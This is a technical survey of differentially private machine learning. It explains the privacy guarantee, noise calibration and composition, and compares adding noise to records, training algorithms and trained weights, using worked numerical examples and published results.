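# Input, Output and Inner Perturbation in Differentially Private Machine Learning

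## Differential privacy and the three places to add noise

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard that limits how much the result of a computation can reveal about any one record in the input data. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006 for statistical databases. The US Census Bureau was the first to deploy it, to publish commuting patterns, and Google and Microsoft later used a version of it to collect telemetry from Chrome and Windows, according to Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal's survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025).

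A training procedure that always returns the same model from the same data cannot be differentially private, except in trivial cases such as a procedure that ignores its data. Differentially private training therefore adds random noise somewhere between the raw records and what is released. The noise can go into the records before training, into the model after training, or into the training algorithm itself. Xu, Du and Wu (2020) call these positions input, output and inner perturbation in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*.

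### What training computes

Most of the theory concerns empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. A model is a function with adjustable numbers, its weights, and a loss function scores how badly a given set of weights predicts one record. ERM picks the weights w with the lowest average loss over n training records:

J(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(w; xᵢ, yᵢ) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

Here xᵢ holds the features of record i, yᵢ is the label to predict, and the last term is the regularisation, which penalises large weights. *Bounding User Contributions* (Amin, Kulesza and colleagues, 2019) defines private ERM as choosing weights that satisfy differential privacy while keeping the average loss close to its minimum. The gap between the average loss and its minimum is the excess risk.

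A loss is convex when the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Any local minimum of a convex loss is therefore also a global minimum. The regularisation term adds at least a fixed amount of upward curvature everywhere, which makes the objective strongly convex and gives it exactly one best set of weights. Privacy proofs rely on this to calculate how far the minimum can move when a single record changes. Neural networks have non-convex losses, so some of the oldest guarantees do not cover them.

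Gradient descent searches for the minimum of the loss in small steps. The gradient ∇J points in the direction the loss rises fastest, so each step moves the weights the opposite way: wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − η∇J(wₖ), where η is the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a small random batch of records at each step, which takes far less computation on large datasets. The weights after each step are called an iterate. One record usually influences many steps, and a privacy analysis has to account for all of them.

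A worked example helps compare the positions. The model is a logistic regression that predicts a yes-or-no label (y = +1 or −1) from a weighted sum of features, trained on n = 10,000 records with 50 features each. The features are scaled so that every record's feature vector x has norm (length) at most 1. With weights w, the loss on one record is ln(1 + exp(−y w·x)), and the regularization strength is λ = 0.01. The gradient of this loss is the feature vector multiplied by a number between −1 and 1, so its norm is also at most 1. The privacy target is ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, which the definition below explains.

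### Why a trained model can reveal its data

A model's weights depend on its training records and can retain traces of individual ones. In a membership inference attack, an outsider tries to work out whether a particular record was in the training set. *SoK* (Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann, 2026), a survey of cryptographic methods for joint training, explains that the attack works because a model is often more confident about records it was trained on, typically because it has overfitted. If everyone in the training set has the same disease, learning that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

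Other attacks recover the records' contents. Das and Mishra (2024), in *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning*, cite 2012 work by Kasiviswanathan, Rudelson and Smith showing that reconstruction attacks can succeed against the outputs of a large class of ERM algorithms, including logistic regression. Models simpler than large neural networks can therefore also leak training data.

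Deleting names from a dataset does not ensure privacy, as researchers showed when they matched "anonymous" Netflix ratings from 2006 to real viewers. Publishing only aggregates does not ensure it either. Suppose a hospital publishes an exact average over 10,000 patients and then, after one patient leaves, an exact average over the remaining 9,999. Anyone can multiply each average by its number of patients and subtract to get the missing patient's value. In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed more generally that sufficiently accurate answers to enough questions about a dataset will expose the dataset. Work on their attacks led directly to differential privacy.

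### The guarantee

Two datasets are neighbours when they differ in one record. A randomised procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outcomes,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

When δ = 0, the guarantee is called "pure" ε-differential privacy. At ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.72, so one person's record can make an outcome at most 2.72 times as likely, apart from the small allowance δ.

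An attacker trying to decide whether a record was in the data can raise a false alarm or miss a true member. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal restate the definition of differential privacy as a limit on the two errors together: e^ε · P(false alarm) + P(miss) ≥ 1 − δ, and likewise with the errors swapped. With ε = 1 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the attacker can catch at most about 13.6% of true members. With ε = 10 and the same false-alarm rate, this inequality no longer limits how many the attacker can catch. Both values are relevant because *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) reports that ordinary database statistics usually get an ε below 1, while deep learning practice relaxes the limit to 10.

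In the worst case, a procedure that meets the definition could still expose each record outright with probability δ, or δn records on average. Ponomareva and colleagues therefore repeat the usual advice to keep δ well below 1/n. In the example, 1/n is 0.0001 and δ is a tenth of that, so even this worst case would expose 0.1 records on average. The guarantee of the standard mechanisms weakens gradually rather than failing abruptly in this way.

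Two conventions can change what a given ε means. The first is how neighbouring datasets differ. Some authors add or remove a record, some blank it out, and others replace it with any other record. In a sum of numbers between −1 and 1, removing one number shifts the sum by at most 1, but replacing −1 with +1 shifts it by 2. Ponomareva and colleagues therefore treat a replace-one guarantee as roughly twice as strong as an add-or-remove guarantee with the same ε. The worked example uses replace-one, which keeps the dataset at 10,000 records and makes its size public.

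The privacy unit, or what counts as one record, matters more. Often it is one training example, but a single person may have written hundreds of them. Guarantees for small units extend to groups, but they weaken quickly as the group grows. Ponomareva and colleagues take a model with ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴ per example, and let each user contribute up to 20 examples. The guarantee for a whole user is then ε = 40 with δ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁶, and a factor of e⁴⁰ gives no meaningful protection. When people contribute many records, it is better to make the user the privacy unit from the start. In the worked example each person contributes one record, so the two units are the same.

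### How much noise

The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity Δ = max ‖f(D) − f(D′)‖, the most that a computed quantity f can change when one record changes. The maximum is over all possible pairs of neighbouring datasets, not only pairs that include the actual dataset. For the average feature vector in the example, replacing one record of norm at most 1 changes the sum by at most 2 and the average by at most 2/10,000, so Δ = 0.0002.

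Many quantities have infinite sensitivity until someone limits each person's contribution. Amin and colleagues illustrate this with a sum of non-negative numbers, one per user. Since a user could submit any number, the sensitivity is infinite and no finite amount of noise is enough. Capping every contribution at T reduces the sensitivity to T but undercounts users above the cap. The expected error is then at most T/ε + Σ max(0, xᵢ − T). This bound is smallest when T is the ⌈1/ε⌉-th largest contribution, which is the tenth largest at ε = 0.1. The best T does not depend on how far the larger contributions exceed it. Training algorithms for neural networks cap gradients in the same way.

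With the sensitivity in hand, there are two standard ways to add noise. The Laplace mechanism draws noise for each coordinate from a Laplace distribution, which is sharply peaked at zero, with scale Δ₁/ε. Here Δ₁ measures change as the sum of absolute differences across coordinates. The mechanism gives pure ε-differential privacy. The Gaussian mechanism draws from a normal distribution and measures change by ordinary Euclidean length, Δ₂. It needs a positive δ, and its classical calibration is

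σ = Δ₂ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

In the example, δ = 10⁻⁵ and ε = 1, so the noise on each coordinate has a standard deviation of √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε ≈ 4.85 times the sensitivity. For the average feature vector this is 0.00097, under 1% of the size of a typical feature in a vector of length 1 with 50 features.

There is a catch at exactly ε = 1. Xu and colleagues state the formula for ε up to and including 1, but Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, state it only for ε strictly below 1, and they prove that its 1/ε scaling cannot continue indefinitely for larger values. They also supply an exact test. Gaussian noise meets the guarantee if and only if

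Φ(Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) − e^ε · Φ(−Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. At σ = 4.845Δ the left side is about 4 × 10⁻⁸, some 250 times smaller than the permitted 10⁻⁵. The classical figure is safe here, and wasteful: the smallest σ that passes the test is about 3.73Δ. The worked example keeps 4.85, since anyone can check it with a calculator and much of the literature uses the same formula.

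The Gaussian mechanism gives a weaker guarantee but adds less noise in high dimensions. A change of Euclidean length Δ₂ spread evenly over 50 coordinates has an absolute sum of √50 · Δ₂, about seven times as large. Laplace noise calibrated to this sum has a standard deviation of 10Δ₂ per coordinate, compared with 4.85Δ₂ for the Gaussian mechanism. The gap widens with the number of weights, which is why most machine learning uses Gaussian noise.

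### Post-processing and composition

Two properties allow people to build private training out of these small parts. The first is post-processing, which means that anything computed only from an (ε, δ)-differentially private result is also private, with the same ε and δ. An attacker therefore cannot weaken the guarantee by analysing the result further, unless they return to the raw data. Because the noise distribution is public, Balle and Wang can also shrink noisy answers towards plausible values to recover accuracy without weakening the guarantee.

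Composition bounds the total privacy loss when several private procedures use the same data. In the simplest version the losses add up, so procedures with guarantees (ε₁, δ₁), …, (εₖ, δₖ) together satisfy (Σεᵢ, Σδᵢ)-differential privacy. This bound holds for any private procedures, but it is very loose over long runs.

A tighter account of Gaussian noise came from Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*. Their zero-concentrated differential privacy, or zCDP, replaces ε and δ with a single number ρ. It requires that the Rényi divergence of order α, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, stays below ρα between the outcomes on neighbouring datasets, for every α above 1. One use of Gaussian noise costs ρ = Δ²/2σ², and the ρ values of successive releases simply add. At the end a single conversion returns to the usual form, for whatever δ one chooses:

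ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

For the noise derived above, ρ = 1/(2 × 23.47) ≈ 0.0213, which converts to ε ≈ 1.01. So for one release, zCDP gives a slightly worse bound than the classical formula.

The difference appears over many releases. Suppose that training makes 100 noisy computations on the full dataset, each with sensitivity Δ, and the total must stay at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. Under simple composition, each computation gets ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁷, and the classical formula requires noise with a standard deviation of about 572Δ. Under zCDP, each computation gets a hundredth of the total budget of ρ ≈ 0.0208, and the standard deviation is about 49Δ, nearly twelve times smaller for the same overall privacy guarantee. For a fixed total budget, the noise needed at each step under zCDP grows with the square root of the number of steps. Without such accounting, adding noise throughout a long training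 run would be impractical.

### Three positions and their reasons

Xu and colleagues sort the literature by where the noise enters. Under input perturbation, they cite a 2013 paper on local privacy by Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright. The argument for adding noise to the records is that post-processing preserves differential privacy, so the guarantee covers every model anyone trains on the noisy records, as well as publication of the noisy dataset itself. People can also add the noise on their own devices, before anybody collects the data.

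The drawback is that the noise has to hide a whole record, not just one record's small share of an average. *Differentially Private Range Queries with Correlated Input Perturbation* (2024), which concerns database queries rather than learning, describes how the error grows when an analyst aggregates noisy entries. If n records have independent errors of the same typical size, the typical error in their sum is √n times as large, or 100 times for 10,000 records. However, individuals do not always add the noise to their own records. *Input Perturbation* (2020) presents a method that perturbs the data but has an (ε, δ) guarantee proved for the final model, which places it somewhere between the two arrangements.

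In output perturbation, the developer trains on clean data with any reliable solver and adds noise once, at the end, so there is no long series of releases to account for. But someone must prove a bound on how much the result can change when one record changes. This is feasible for a strongly convex problem such as the worked example. Capano and colleagues consider it infeasible for neural networks, whose weights depend on the data in ways too complex to bound usefully.

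Inner perturbation changes the learning algorithm. Xu and colleagues cite Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2011), who add a random term to the objective before minimising it, and Abadi and colleagues (2016), who add noise to the gradient at every step. Adding noise to gradients is useful because a gradient is much simpler than a trained network, and clipping directly bounds each record's influence on it, whatever the shape of the loss. The final weights keep the privacy guarantee by post-processing, but each step adds to the total privacy loss through composition. Adding noise to the objective avoids this accumulation but requires a convex loss.

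### Other ways to divide the field

Other authors divide the options differently. Capano and colleagues split the inner family, listing input, loss, gradient and output separately, with noise on predicted labels as an extra. *AdaCliP* (2019) lists input, output, objective, and a change to the optimisation algorithm. *Data Heterogeneity Differential Privacy* (2020) recognises only output, gradient and objective perturbation. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal mention input noise but call it uncommon in machine learning because it may disturb the data too much for learning to be possible. Jarin and Eshete give the most fine-grained scheme in *DP-UTIL* (2021), marking five places for noise in one short training algorithm.

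Ponomareva and colleagues start from what the developer intends to release and distinguish noise added to the input, during training or to the predictions. *Advancing privacy in learning analytics using differential privacy* (2025) uses the same division for educational data.

| | Records | Objective | Gradients | Trained weights | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | input | inner | inner | output | output, by the work they cite |
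| Capano and colleagues | input | loss | gradient | output | label |
| Jarin and Eshete | input | objective | gradient | output | prediction |
| Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal | uncommon | objective | training mechanism | output | output |
| Ponomareva and colleagues | input | training | training | training | prediction |

Most of these disagreements are about labels, but the one over the last two columns has practical consequences. Balle and Wang, for instance, use "output perturbation" for noise on any computed answer, which includes a noisy gradient. Xu and colleagues define output perturbation as noise added to the model after training, yet the work they cite for it, *Model-agnostic private learning* by Bassily, Thakurta and Thakkar (2018), protects a group of models' answers to queries. Ponomareva and colleagues classify noisy weights as private training and noisy answers as private prediction.

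A developer can add noise to a model's weights or to its predictions after ordinary training. Noisy weights can be published, and by post-processing the model can then answer any number of questions without further privacy loss. If only the predictions are noisy, the developer has to keep the model behind an interface, and the privacy budget limits how many answers it can give because their privacy losses accumulate under composition. Ponomareva and colleagues rate predictions as the easiest place to add noise, with the smallest loss of accuracy, as long as the number of answers stays small.

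## Input perturbation: adding noise to records before training

The case for input perturbation is strongest when people randomise their own data, because no company, hospital or server ever holds the original records. Dufraiche, Mangold and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Locally Private Examples by Inverse Weierstrass Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*, write that this removes the risk of attackers breaking into a central database and of the organisation that runs it misusing the data.

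The noisy records can also be reused to train other models. A hospital could publish randomised patient records once, and researchers could fit a logistic regression to them this year and a neural network the next without any further loss of privacy.

### Local differential privacy

The formal guarantee is local differential privacy, or LDP. A randomiser M takes one person's record and returns a noisy version of it. It satisfies (ε, δ)-LDP if, for every two possible records z and z′ and every set C of possible outputs,

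P[M(z) ∈ C] ≤ e^ε · P[M(z′) ∈ C] + δ

This is the inequality from the central model, with single records in place of datasets. Here z and z′ can be any two records, however different. At ε = 1, one person's record can therefore be at most 2.72 times as likely as another's to produce a given noisy record, apart from the small allowance δ.

If everyone randomises their record in this way, replacing one person changes only that person's output. The noisy dataset and any model trained on it then satisfy replace-one differential privacy in the central sense, with the same ε and δ. The reverse does not hold, because a central guarantee for a model does not protect the records from the party that trains it.

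### Randomising a label and its features

The simplest local mechanism is randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys on sensitive questions. For a label of +1 or −1, each person reports the true label with probability q = 1/(1 + e^−ε) and the opposite label otherwise. At ε = 1, these probabilities are 73.1% and 26.9%. Their ratio is exactly e, so the mechanism meets the definition with δ = 0.

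An analyst can correct for the flips. Suppose 30% of the 10,000 people in the worked example have the label +1. On average, 40.8% of the reports will be +1, and the formula (share + q − 1)/(2q − 1) converts this back to 30%. The random flips leave a standard error of about one percentage point, which shrinks as more people respond.

Features need more noise. Two records of norm at most 1 can be 2 apart, so the sensitivity of a single record is 2, and the classical Gaussian formula gives a standard deviation of 2 × 4.85 ≈ 9.7 per coordinate. A typical feature in the example is about 0.14, so the noise is nearly 70 times as large. Averaging all 10,000 noisy feature vectors reduces the error to 0.097 per coordinate, still 100 times the noise that a trusted holder would add to the same average.

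Noise of 9.7 uses the whole budget of ε = 1 on the features. If the label also needs protection, the feature and label budgets add up, as in the mechanism that Dufraiche and colleagues study. With an equal split of 0.5 each, the noise on the features doubles to 19.4 and the label stays unchanged with a probability of 62.2%. The calculations below keep 9.7, which makes the method look better than it would if the label were also protected.

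### Why more data does not remove the bias

Noise with mean zero cancels out of an average. A loss function, however, is usually curved, and noise that passes through a curve does not cancel. The squared loss ½(w·x − y)² shows this most clearly. Replace x with x + z, where z is Gaussian noise with variance σ² in every coordinate. The prediction error w·x − y becomes (w·x − y) + w·z, and squaring it gives

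½(w·x − y)² + (w·x − y)(w·z) + ½(w·z)²

The middle term averages to zero because z does. The last term cannot, since a square is never negative, and the average of (w·z)² is σ²‖w‖². The expected loss on a noisy record is therefore

½(w·x − y)² + (σ²/2)‖w‖²

The additional term has the same form as the regularisation term, with σ² in place of λ. In the worked example, σ² is about 94, more than 9,000 times the λ of 0.01 that the developer chose. The additional term does not depend on the number of records n, so ten times as many noisy records would give a more precise estimate of the same wrong weights.

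Regularisation this strong shrinks the weights almost to nothing, and it shrinks some more than others. Uniform shrinking would not harm a linear classifier, which uses only the sign of w·x, but uneven shrinking changes its predictions. If the features are uncorrelated, the weight on a feature with mean square a keeps a fraction (a + λ)/(a + λ + σ²) of the size it would have without noise. A feature with a mean square of 0.5 keeps 0.54% of its weight, and one with a mean square of 0.01 keeps 0.021%, so the second feature's influence relative to the first falls by a factor of about 25.

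Noise distorts other losses differently. For the exponential loss exp(−y w·x), Gaussian noise multiplies the average loss by exp(σ²‖w‖²/2), which is about 10²⁰ for weights of length 1 in the worked example. Flipping labels distorts the loss further, because it mixes the loss on the true labels with the loss on the opposite ones.

### Inverting the noise

Dufraiche and colleagues describe the bias exactly and then undo it. Their starting point is the Weierstrass transform, which replaces a function f by its average under Gaussian noise:

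W[f](x) = E[f(x + z)], with z drawn from a normal distribution of variance σ² in each coordinate

Averaging over noise smooths a function in the way that heat spreads through a material, and the heat equation supplies a formula for the result. For functions that do not grow too fast,

W[f] = f + (σ²/2)·Lf + (σ⁴/8)·L²f + …

where L is the Laplacian, the sum of the second derivatives with respect to each feature, and the general term is σ^2k/(2^k k!) times the k-th repeated Laplacian. Everything after the first term is bias. For the squared loss, the Laplacian is ‖w‖² and all later terms are zero, which reproduces the result above. In 1995, Christopher Bishop had already shown that a little input noise acts approximately as regularisation, and his approximation matches this series cut off after the second term.

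The inverse transform has the same terms with alternating signs:

W⁻¹[f] = f − (σ²/2)·Lf + (σ⁴/8)·L²f − …

Evaluating W⁻¹[f] on a noisy record gives, on average, the value of f on the clean record. For the squared loss, this means subtracting (σ²/2)‖w‖², which cancels the regularisation that the noise accidentally adds. Label flips have a similar correction. At ε = 1, the learner takes 1.582 times the loss for the reported label and subtracts 0.582 times the loss for the opposite label.

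The training algorithm, IWP-SGD, applies both corrections to the gradient. It takes the noisy records one at a time, computes the corrected gradient, moves the weights a small step and projects them back into a bounded set if they leave it. It uses each record only once because, after a record has influenced the weights, its noise is no longer independent of them, and the argument that the corrected gradient is right on average no longer holds. Additional passes would cause no further privacy loss, since training on the noisy records is post-processing.

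If the average loss over the population is smooth and strongly convex, the expected squared distance between IWP-SGD's weights and the best weights falls as 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors. IWP-SGD needs one noisy copy of each record. Earlier one-shot methods either needed several copies to make their bias small or asked people to evaluate the loss on a grid of possible models, which becomes impractical as the number of weights grows.

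Adding noise to the records increases variance. The bound contains the factor log(1.25/δ)/εₓ², where εₓ is the privacy budget for the features. It also contains a constant that depends on the loss, and for the squared loss this constant makes the bound grow with the square of the number of features. The bound is inversely proportional to the square of the strong convexity parameter, so weakly regularised problems need far more data.

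Dufraiche and colleagues compared training on clean data with naive training and IWP-SGD on noisy data, using the exponential loss and δ = 10⁻⁵. On a million synthetic records, with two features at ε = 2 and ten features at ε = 5, naive training converged to the wrong model while IWP-SGD followed the clean-data curve. They then used US census survey data with at most four features to predict income (668,859 rows) and public health insurance coverage (883,984 rows). At ε = 2, naive training again stopped at a visibly higher loss. IWP-SGD came close to the clean result, and the remaining gap disappeared when they averaged the models from repeated draws of the noise, as expected if only variance remained.

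The experiments use favourable conditions, with few features, hundreds of thousands of records, and a regularisation strength of 5 or 10, compared with 0.01 in the worked example. With 50 features and 10,000 records, removing the bias would not be enough. To fit a squared loss, the learner has to estimate the mean square of each feature by averaging the noisy squares and subtracting the noise variance, 94. The random error in that estimate is about 1.3, while the true value is at most 0.02 on average. Reducing the error to 0.02 would take about 44 million records.

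The series does not converge for the logistic loss in the worked example, because the derivatives of that loss grow too fast. Dufraiche and colleagues cut the series off after a few terms and obtained similar experimental results. They checked this approximation numerically for noise variances up to 50, but the worked example needs 94.

### Asking people about a trained classifier

Another way to handle the noise is to train many weak classifiers and test which are worth keeping. *Classification Under Local Differential Privacy with Model Reversal and Model Averaging* (Qin and Bai, 2026) divides the participants into two groups. Each person in the training group releases noisy features and a randomised label, and the server trains each classifier on a small sample of these records. Each person in the evaluation group receives one trained classifier, tries it on their own clean record and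 uses randomised response to report whether it was right.

The evaluation group can answer much more accurately because each person reports a single right-or-wrong answer and can use the whole privacy budget on it. At ε = 1, that answer is reported unchanged with a probability of 73.1%. Splitting the same budget equally across eight features and a label leaves 0.11 for each value, and the label is then reported unchanged with a probability of 52.8%, barely better than a coin toss. The single answer also reflects how the features and the label are related, information that adding noise to each value separately largely destroys.

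The server uses the answers in two ways. In model reversal, it flips every prediction of a classifier whose estimated accuracy is below 50%, so a classifier with 40% accuracy becomes one with 60% accuracy. In model averaging, it discards classifiers whose estimated accuracy is below a cutoff and weights the rest by how far they exceed it.

Qin and Bai tested the combination on 2,768 diabetes records and 4,653 employee records, each with eight features. The table gives the percentage of wrong predictions on clean test data, averaged over 500 random splits.

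| ε | Diabetes: one classifier on all noisy data | Diabetes: reversal and averaging | Employees: one classifier on all noisy data | Employees: reversal and averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.8 | 43.4 | 48.3 | 44.2 |
| 0.5 | 46.3 | 34.5 | 43.6 | 34.4 |
| 1 | 41.6 | 34.3 | 39.1 | 34.4 |
| 5 | 34.3 | 34.3 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| 10 | 34.3 | 34.3 | 34.4 | 34.2 |
| 1,000 | 22.1 | 23.0 | 29.5 | 29.7 |

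The gains at ε = 0.5 and ε = 1 look large, but the flat stretch from 1 to 10 is suspicious. On the diabetes data, several quite different methods have an error of exactly 34.31% at ε = 5. A classifier that ignored the features and always predicted the more common label would produce a plateau like this. Qin and Bai do not give the share of each label in these two datasets, so readers cannot rule this out from the table. At ε = 1,000, with hardly any noise, the error on the diabetes data drops to about 22%, so the features contain information that the private classifiers did not use.

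The accuracy estimates are noisy. In the diabetes experiment, 60 people judged each classifier, and at ε = 1 the estimated accuracy can have a standard error of up to 14 percentage points. Reversal also helps only if classifiers do better or worse than chance. In Qin and Bai's simulations under heavy noise, one type of classifier had error rates ranging from 10% to 90% and gained a lot from reversal, while the other types had error rates clustered around 50%.

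Their theory has the same obstacle as the squared loss. They bound the excess risk on clean data by the excess risk on noisy data plus three terms for the difference between the clean and noisy distributions. These terms do not depend on the size of the training sample. Reversal and averaging reduce the bound but do not remove them.

### One-shot release and interactive training

In Qin and Bai's method, each participant answers once, but the questions put to the evaluation group depend on what the training group sent. This loses some of the reusability of input perturbation, because an evaluation of one classifier is of little use for training another.

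*Convex Optimization with Local Label Differential Privacy* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the two extremes of interaction. In a non-interactive, or one-shot, scheme, each person randomises their data without seeing anyone else's output. In a fully interactive scheme, the analyst may question anyone, in any order and any number of times, and may base each question on all earlier answers. The privacy guarantee must then cover the complete transcript of questions and answers.

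In the best-known interactive approach, which John Duchi, Michael Jordan and Martin Wainwright introduced in 2013, people send noisy gradients to a server. The server sends the current weights to one person, who computes the gradient of the loss on their own record, randomises it and sends it back. The server then moves the weights a step in the opposite direction and repeats the process with the next person. If each of the 10,000 people responds only once, nobody's privacy loss accumulates. Anyone who responds several times has to divide their privacy budget among the responses.

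In the worked example, a gradient has norm at most 1, just like a record, so Gaussian noise on it also has a standard deviation of 9.7. But each person applies the curved loss function to their clean record and adds the noise afterwards. The server only adds the noisy gradient to the weights, so the noise averages to zero and leaves no bias to correct. One gradient covers both the features and the label, so the privacy budget doesn't have to be split between them.

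Such schemes have features of both input and inner perturbation. The noise is added to gradients, as in DP-SGD, the standard method for training neural networks privately. But each person adds the noise to their own gradient before sharing it, so the guarantee is local. Training is unbiased, but the developer cannot reuse the noisy gradients, because each is specific to one loss function and one set of weights. Each person must also be reachable when it is their turn to contribute.

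The accuracy gained from interaction depends on the problem. Dufraiche and colleagues compare their one-shot rate with a 2017 result on interactive training by Adam Smith, Abhradeep Thakurta and Jalaj Upadhyay. Both error bounds fall as 1/n, but the one-shot bound grows quadratically with the number of weights, while the interactive bound grows linearly. With 50 features, the bounds differ by a factor of 50, ignoring other constants.

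### Protecting only the labels

Sometimes only the label is secret. For example, a patient's age and home region may be semi-public while the diagnosis is confidential. Label differential privacy uses the usual differential privacy inequality but compares only datasets that differ in one person's label. In its local version, each person sends their features unchanged and randomises the label.

Randomising only the labels removes the largest source of noise in the worked example. The labels get randomised response at ε = 1, and the learner applies the correction with weights of 1.582 and −0.582. The corrected logistic gradient has norm at most 1.6, whereas the Gaussian noise on a full record has a typical norm of 68.

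The guarantee is correspondingly narrower. Chua and colleagues stress that it protects only the information about a label that the features don't already reveal. If the features determine the diagnosis, anyone who sees them can work it out, whatever the value of ε.

Randomised response becomes inefficient with more than two possible labels. Chua and colleagues consider K labels, a convex loss whose gradient has norm at most L, and weights from a region of diameter R. Their bounds on the excess risk, measured on the population the data come from, replace a linear dependence on K with a dependence on √K. The table's entries are multiples of RL/√n, up to constant factors.

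| Privacy level | Earlier bound, with randomised response | New bound |
|---|---|---|
| ε ≤ 1 | K/ε | √K/ε |
| 1 ≤ ε ≤ ln K | K/e^ε | √(K/e^ε) |
| ε ≥ ln K | 1 | 1 |

For 100 labels at ε = 1, the new bound is ten times smaller. Since the risk falls as 1/√n, a hundredth of the participants is enough to match the old bound. At the weakest privacy level, label privacy increases the bound by at most a constant factor.

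The improvement comes from asking each person for a set of labels. Each person includes the true label with probability ½ and every other label independently with probability 1/(e^ε + 1), which is 26.9% at ε = 1. With 100 labels, the average set then contains about 27 of them. The server computes the gradient for every possible label, multiplies it by 3.16 if the label is in the set and by −1.16 if it is not (at ε = 1), and adds the results. On average, the sum equals the gradient for the true label, because the other labels contribute zero.

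Chua and colleagues also prove that, once n is large enough, no local method can improve on the one-shot method's worst-case error by more than a constant factor, even with full interaction. They construct a learning problem whose best weights encode the frequencies of the labels. A learner that beat the bound would estimate those frequencies more accurately than the limit earlier work had proved for LDP. Much of the remaining error comes from the local model itself, since with a trusted data holder the error grows only with a power of log K.

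### Input noise that protects only the model

Full local differential privacy (LDP) requires enough noise to hide a whole record. A developer who mainly wants to protect the finished model can add far less, because the noise from many records accumulates during training.

*Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization with Input Perturbation* (Fukuchi, Tran and Sakuma, 2017) derives how little noise is enough for differential privacy when contributors add it themselves. Everyone agrees on ε, δ and the number of participants n in advance. Each contributor then sends one noisy message and needs no further contact, which suits phones with unreliable connections.

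The method requires a loss that is quadratic in the weights, of the form ½(q·w)² − p·w + s, where the vectors q and p and the number s come from one person's record. For linear regression, q is the feature vector and p is the feature vector times the target. Each contributor adds Gaussian noise to q and p with a variance proportional to 1/n. When the database sums the contributions, the noise on the p vectors adds up to a random linear term whose size does not depend on n. The noise on the q vectors adds up to something close to σ²‖w‖²/2, the same term that caused the bias earlier.

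Input noise adds a random linear term and some extra regularisation to the training loss. Objective perturbation, one of the inner methods, adds the same two kinds of term, so Fukuchi and colleagues use its privacy proof to show that the trained model satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy. Because the loss is averaged over n records, both terms affect it less as n grows. The excess risk falls as 1/n, the same rate as for objective perturbation.

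Contributors get much less protection against the database. Their local guarantee is of order √(nε), so it weakens as more people join. With n = 10,000, 50 features, ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and a quadratic loss whose gradient and curvature are at most 1, the noise is about 0.1 per coordinate on p and 0.02 on q. The formula then gives a local ε of about 600, which is no useful protection. Contributors can ask for more noise, which replaces ε with αε for some α below 1. But keeping the local guarantee constant as n grows requires α to shrink as 1/n, and the bound on the excess risk, which is proportional to 1/(αn), then stops improving with more data.

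The experiments used US census records from 2000, with the number of training records n ranging from 128 to about two million. In both linear and logistic regression, input perturbation approached the accuracy of objective perturbation and of non-private training as n grew. It did slightly worse on small samples in logistic regression, where a quadratic can only approximate the loss. The experiments set δ = 0.01, which is above the usual ceiling of 1/n at every sample size tested.

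*Input Perturbation* (2020) gives a privacy guarantee for the final model. Its noise variance is proportional to T log(1/δ)/(n(n−1)ε²) for T training steps, so the standard deviation falls roughly as 1/n, compared with 1/√n in Fukuchi and colleagues' method. The method relies on noise added to a record carrying through to its gradient and eventually to the weights. For the original data, the paper claims only "some kind of privacy", with no formal guarantee.

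The formula gives each record about as much noise as ordinary gradient perturbation gives to the average gradient over all n records. The algorithm writes the same symbol z for every record, which is consistent with all records sharing one draw. Shared noise survives the averaging, but anyone who sees two noisy records can subtract one from the other and learn the exact difference between the originals. If each record instead received its own independent draw, the average would contain √n times less noise, or 100 times less in the worked example, and the standard argument for gradient noise would no longer support the guarantee. On either reading, the noise is no substitute for LDP against an untrusted database.

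### Training on private synthetic data

To release reusable data, a trusted holder can generate artificial records instead of adding noise to real ones. The holder computes statistics of the real data, adds noise to them, builds a generator that matches the noisy statistics, and draws the artificial records from it. By post-processing, any model trained on these records has the same privacy guarantee as the noisy statistics. Unlike LDP, this method requires the holder to see the raw data.

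When the data holder adds noise to totals instead of individual records, the noise has to hide only one person's share of each total. Suppose the holder counts how often a yes-or-no feature occurs with each of two labels, which gives four counts. Replacing one person can lower one count by 1 and raise another by 1, so adding Laplace noise of scale 2 to each count is enough at ε = 1. In a dataset of 10,000 people, this noise has a standard deviation of 2.8 people, whereas randomised response on the label alone leaves an error of about 96 people in the total for that label.

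Choosing the statistics is difficult. A complete table for 50 yes-or-no features and a label has 2⁵¹ cells, over two quadrillion, and almost all of them would contain only noise. The holder therefore has to pick a limited number of small tables and divide the privacy budget among them. Models trained on the artificial records cannot learn a relationship that none of those tables captured, and drawing more records from the same generator does not correct its errors.

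## Output perturbation of the trained weights

Wu, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Bolt-on Differential Privacy for Scalable Stochastic Gradient Descent-based Analytics*, call adding noise to the finished weights a "bolt-on" approach because the training code doesn't change. They had spoken to developers at several database companies and found that none of the major tools for training models inside a database offered private SGD. Methods that add noise at every gradient step need changes deep in the training code, and drawing all that noise slows training. The bolt-on approach avoids both problems, as long as the holder keeps the intermediate weights secret.

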